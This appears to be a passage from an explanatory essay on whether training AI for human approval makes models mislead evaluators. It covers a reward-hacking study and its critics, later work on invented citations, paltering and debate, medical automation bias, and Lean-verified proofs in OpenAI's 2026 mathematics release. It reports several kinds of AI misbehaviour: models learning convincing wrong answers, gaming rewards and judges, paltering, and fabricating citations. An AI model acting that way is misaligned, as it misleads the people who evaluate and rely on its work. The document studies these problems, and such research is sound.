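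Their test for reward hacking is also strict, since it requires accuracy to fall. A model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays near chance would not count as reward hacking under this test, but it would still mislead more evaluators.

They did not rerun the reading task with the other reward model, although they expect that its faults had the same effect. They also did not rerun the programming task or repeat any of the measurements with people. So nobody has shown how often evaluators would accept the corrected model's wrong answers, which might still be very convincing.

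Even in that case, the higher accuracy would help. After the original training, about 50 of every hundred answers were wrong, and evaluators would accept about 35 of those. After the corrected training, 28 were wrong. If evaluators accepted those at the same 70% rate, they would accept about 20, slightly fewer than the 22 or so before any training.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement published with the December version. They wrote that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, because the study aimed to show what happens under flawed supervision. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also pointed out that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They considered the deception unintended because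 they had never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it, though they accepted that others might define "unintended" differently.

This reply is partly persuasive, because some evaluators have no practical way to check an answer, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would be about as unable to tell whether an answer is true as the one in this experiment. But a hurried reader with the story at hand can still look up a quotation, as the evaluators in this study could. It is also unclear from the reply why the model in training should lack access to the evidence it needed, since a developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply it.

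The two sides also disagree about how open the paper was. Chandna and colleagues write that it never mentions the missing stories. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without a story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of it. Readers could not have worked out the actual setup from the table, and the main text presents the training as ordinary.

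This dispute affects the account of the training more than the measurements with people. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. For reading, the safest conclusion is that when training rewards plausibility and gives a model little chance to be right, the model can learn to mislead people who have the evidence but only minutes to examine it. This doesn't show that RLHF usually does this. The programming result is less compromised, but it depends on ten evaluators and nobody has repeated it.

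### Later evidence about training for approval

No later study has repeated both the training and the tests with people in these two fields, but several experiments have tested parts of the claim. Their results suggest that the problem isn't confined to one faulty piece of code.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using approval from a weaker Gemini model (the judge) as the reward. RLAIF is the same kind of training with AI feedback in place of human feedback. The judge could read the whole problem and solution. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

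This pattern could partly reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Training for approval may first make a model more accurate, and make its mistakes more convincing only after the easier gains in accuracy have run out. If so, a rerun in which accuracy improves would not rule out a later decline. But the judge in this experiment was a model, and people may not be misled by the same things.

When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy reached about 75% and stayed there. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials it learned to win almost every time by writing at length. Opposing advocates can therefore protect a judge during training as well as when the judge decides, but only if the critic doesn't also mislead the judge.

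Two 2025 studies looked at sales and advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a model trained on the reactions of a simulated audience wrote product descriptions that real people preferred to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Some of what a model learns from simulated approval therefore works on people, though the gain was small and preferring a description isn't the same as accepting an error. *Machine Bullshit* found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to above 80%. It also increased paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6% in a simulated marketplace, and two other sets of questions showed similar trends.

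In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models at different stages of training on 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Post-training was associated with a rise in invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply increased invented citations in all three fields for post-trained models, but not for most models without post-training. A simple scoring model, based only on surface features of the citations and not on whether the cited works existed, rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

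A rater who counts references without looking them up would make the same mistake. But Naboulsi concludes only that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Contrary to the prediction, invented citations did not increase most where inventing them was most tempting, and the models may have been following the instruction to provide sources. The study also didn't vary the reward or test whether people believed the citations.

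### One general skill or separate tricks

Even if both original results were completely reliable, similar rises in two fields would not show that the same persuasive skill caused both. Wen and colleagues used a different starting model and a different reward in each field, and never tested a model trained in one field on the other, so the two models may have learned different things.

A general skill would carry over to a field in which the model had not been trained for approval, while a field-specific trick would not. Researchers would need to fill all four cells of a table like this one to tell the two apart.

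| Field of training | Rise in false positives when tested in reading | Rise in false positives when tested in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24.1 pp | Not measured |
| Programming | Not measured | 18.3 pp |

If the models learned one general skill, the empty cells would also show substantial rises, rather than the near-zero values expected from separate tricks. A fair test would have to use the same starting model for both tasks and include written explanations with the programs, so that evaluators see arguments that could persuade them.

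The models' behavior suggests that they learned separate tricks. The reading model used ordinary persuasion, defending its answers in words. The programming model gave no argument, and its training rewarded passing simple tests rather than persuading a person. Evaluators accepted its faulty programs largely because the programs passed the evaluators' own tests. Their mistakes came more from inadequate checking than from persuasion, and the ability to get past such tests would not help a model defend a wrong reading of a story.

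The two reading experiments give the strongest hint of a more general skill. One used a reward built for the reading task, and the other used a reward based on people's choices between chatbot answers, yet false positives rose by almost the same amount in both. This fits Barnes's point that the same easily collected feedback is available for every subject. However, when Chandna and colleagues reran this experiment, the reward hacking disappeared.

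Naboulsi's results come closer to a test across fields, because the same models invented citations in law, science and medicine. A model could supply references in any field with a literature. The effect on evaluators would still vary, since a lawyer with a case database can identify a false citation in a minute, while a general reader may never check.

Human evaluation could also fail in several fields at about the same time because a model learned a separate trick for each. This might happen if a developer trained one model on quick human approval in twenty fields at once. The shared cause would then be the training method, not a general skill at persuasion. Evaluation would still fail later in fields with better rewards or stronger checks than in the others.

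Whether a model learns separate tricks for each field or one general skill of persuasion matters most for choosing a remedy. If the tricks are separate, a developer can protect people evaluating code by rewarding the model for passing a wider range of tests, whatever happens in other fields. If the skill is general, a model could learn it from feedback on essays and use it when explaining code, so better tests would help only evaluators who relied on them instead of the explanations. Giving evaluators more time and better ways to check should help in both cases, although specialists with more time than these evaluators had can still accept wrong work.

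## Specialist evaluators with wrong AI advice and with machine-checked proofs

Medicine is a good field for testing whether expertise protects evaluators, because doctors train for years and their mistakes can injure patients. Medical researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In a typical experiment, doctors assess cases with advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers count how often the doctors follow the wrong advice.

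### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest estimate comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious an image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

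| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 16 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 13 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.6 |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The table compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with unaided reading, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

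The same ratio is about 10 for Claude's arguments on the trivia and illusion questions in the American quiz. So a category given without any argument swayed the less experienced radiologists somewhat more than Claude's arguments swayed the quiz takers, and the very experienced ones about half as much. The comparison is rough, because the radiologists had several categories to choose from and had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, whereas the quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful. Still, it shows how much a good record alone can lead even specialists to accept a wrong output.

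Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of an image-reading program rather than a language model. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without the program's annotations. On some scans, the program marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the false mark and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

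Each of those percentages rests on only 30 readings, so a small effect on the very experienced group might not have shown up. The result may also differ from the mammogram result because the advice was easier to check. A mark on a scan points to one spot, where an expert can look and see a normal artery, while a BI-RADS category sums up a whole image and leaves less to check.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports the same tendency more generally, with people deferring more to an AI's output the harder it is to corroborate. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong outputs. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed participants' diagnostic accuracy significantly below their accuracy without AI.

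Expertise therefore seems to increase evaluators' resistance more than the modest effect of prior knowledge in the contests with debaters would suggest. This difference in resistance appears even within one profession, and it is evidence against the premise that all evaluators are about equally resistant.

### Language models as medical advisers

The evidence on language models is less clear. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw deliberately wrong estimates alongside a written "AI interpretation". The researchers counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which is sensible because doctors also make their own mistakes.

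Other studies use a looser measure. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a model's answer. When the answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first, or worse. The estimated odds ratio was about 46, but the plausible range was 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is practically unknown. The "no better" group also includes physicians who were not misled because they ignored a bad answer and kept their own.

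In that study, showing physicians the model's reasoning and analysis did not reduce the effect. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so many seem to have noticed that something was wrong with them.

Some evidence suggests that doctors don't simply defer to AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The physicians would have improved if they had followed it blindly.

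*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, checked physicians' notes for signs of copying from the chatbot. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into groups) could barely distinguish between notes from consultations that used the chatbot and notes from those that didn't, so the physicians were evidently not adopting its assessments wholesale. But the chatbot's advice was not deliberately wrong, and a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty.

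### Deference and argument

All of these experiments measure deference to advice, but the argument about evaluators concerns a system that makes a skilled case for a wrong answer and responds to doubts about it. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how easily such a system would mislead evaluators.

The experiments may understate the danger. Students who were confident and right gave in to GPT-4.5 far more often after a conversation than after a statement alone. A radiologist who hesitates over a wrong category might similarly give in if the system answered each objection. The system could also point out real features of the image that fit the wrong reading, which would be harder to dismiss than a number.

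They may also overstate it. An argument is easier to check than a bare category, because a doctor who reads that a mass has irregular edges can look at the edges. The radiologists also had no reason to suspect the suggestions. If they had known that the system would defend any category it was given, they could sensibly have ignored it and read the image.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written rationales don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The format of an explanation may matter too, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats in radiology. A direct test would give doctors at several levels of seniority the same wrong diagnosis, either as a bare label, with an ordinary explanation, or with the strongest case a model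 can make in conversation. If very experienced doctors rejected the bare label but were persuaded in conversation, expertise would protect evaluators much less than the aneurysm study suggests.

### Recognising dishonesty

Part of an evaluator's resistance to being misled might be the same in every field. An evaluator who can't check a claim can still try to judge whether its source is being honest, which doesn't require knowing chemistry or tax law.

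People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged in real time, with no special training or aids, whether statements were true or lies. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

In the terms of the first section's illustration, this is a very weak check. People took 53% of lies for the truth, so the impression that someone is honest is only

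$$\frac{0.61}{0.53} \approx 1.15$$

times as likely to come from a truth as from a lie. The impression that someone is lying counts against them by about 1.2 to 1 (0.47 divided by 0.39). Either way, a person who starts at 50% should end up within about five points of where they began.

In studies that compared experts with laypeople, Bond and DePaulo found practically no difference in how accurately the two groups detected lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) also reports that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than others, and that accuracy varies little between settings or individuals.

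Evaluators in every field are about equally poor at sensing dishonesty, which supports the premise that they have similar resistance. This does little for the argument as a whole, because the ability multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, so nearly all of an evaluator's resistance must come from checks on the work itself, and those checks differ enormously between fields.

The lie-detection studies are also about people, who have faces and voices and usually know when they are lying. A language model's text has no face or voice, and a model that learned to defend wrong answers because evaluators approved of them may give no sign that an answer is wrong. Evaluators' accuracy with such text could well be lower than 54%.

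Evaluators who inspect the work itself can sometimes resist an AI's persuasion. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an open-source maintainer had refused malicious code despite pressure from an AI agent.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Mathematics has the strongest check of any field in this comparison because a program called a proof assistant can check proofs written in a formal language. AI developers mostly use the proof assistant Lean for their announcements.

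To use Lean, someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, in which every term has an exact definition, and then writes the proof. A small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof. An author can fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean flags this. A complete proof contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms of its own.

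The kernel checks only the formal proof, so the accompanying paper, a confident tone and a good record have no effect on the result. An accepted proof also covers every case in the theorem, whereas the evaluators in the programming experiment had ten minutes to try a few inputs. In the illustration, resistance to a false formal statement is effectively unlimited, unless Lean itself has a fault. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a biopsy, which settles many diagnoses, but no hospital would perform one after every mammogram.

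The kernel's indifference to prose also means that its approval doesn't extend to the prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, which claims that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. This can't be right, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and *p*(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn this argument into a Lean proof. It found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a valid proof with those.

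The theorem is true, so Lean's acceptance was correct. But a reader who saw the faulty argument next to a Lean certificate might well conclude that Lean had checked that argument.

### The mathematics that OpenAI released in 2026

OpenAI has tested machine checking of proofs on a large scale. In August 2026 it released ten results on open problems, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model formalized every argument in Lean. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. In the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and says each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

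*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. For the rest, the evaluator has only the prose, and OpenAI warned that these results could contain problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

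Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because these are only the errors found early. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which were more than half.

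The withdrawals don't measure how much the certificates help. Three papers that share one sign error count as one mistake, and a paper whose theorem has a valid Lean proof can still contain a bad argument. To measure that, reviewers would need to examine both groups of results equally closely and count false theorems separately from faulty write-ups.

Even specialists find the prose hard to review. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them.

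AI systems also make mistakes unlike human ones. Mohammed Abouzaid works on First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he describes errors that no person who understood the vocabulary would make. A mathematician can safely skim the routine parts of a colleague's proof, because someone who handles the hard ideas well seldom gets those parts wrong. The same habit can lead mathematicians to miss errors in an AI's proof, a weakness that laypeople don't have.

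Even within the same field or batch of papers, proof checkers that no argument can influence verify some outputs, while tired experts judge others. Greater persuasiveness might help a model a lot with the experts, but it wouldn't help with the proof checkers.

Machine-checked proofs also keep evaluators from dismissing correct results. Bauerschmidt's instinct to delete a badly written paper is reasonable when most such papers are worthless, but it would also discard any that contained a true theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians have kept working through OpenAI's September paper on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow, because its Lean proof convinced them that the effort was worthwhile.

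### Whether the formal version says what was meant

Lean establishes that a formal statement is true. Someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the theorem they wanted.

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both even and odd is provable, because there are no such numbers. That contradiction is obvious, but one in a long list of technical conditions can be harder to spot, and Lean would still accept the proof. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

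Checking the formal statement of a result is often much less work than checking the proof. One 199-page manuscript claims a major advance on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues found that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which they judged left little room for rigging. An evaluator who can read those lines doesn't need to be persuaded by the manuscript. There is more to check when a result needs new definitions, particularly if the AI system wrote them.

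Matching the whole paper to the Lean code is harder, and this is where Bastounis and colleagues found problems with the Navier-Stokes work. One step of the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives by the size of another function and its derivatives. The superscript in each expression gives the highest derivative that counts:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

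The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of *F*, so it proves less than the paper claims. At another step, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who uses the paper's stronger bound in their own work would be relying on a step that the certificate doesn't cover.

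Their paper also argues that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. That claim is about all possible texts, so a competent mathematician could still read a particular nine-line statement correctly.

### Whether the result matters

Lean accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or profound, so it can't help anyone decide what deserves attention, funding or a prize. A persuasive introduction can make a minor result look important, and evaluators have little except their own sense of the field to counter it.

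AI systems already have some influence over which mathematical questions are considered important. The release claims to prove 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but Leech and colleagues point out that AI systems drew up that ranking. Infobae reports that several mathematicians also suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions are so specialised or go against what experts believed. If it did, there may be no human question to compare the formal statement with, and the evaluator has to judge from the model's own account whether the question was worth asking.

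When a proof is too long to read in full and people have to judge it from the text, its acceptance also depends on whether it convinces them. In late October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but it has withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with them. Hindustan Times quotes the committee's members as saying that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it.
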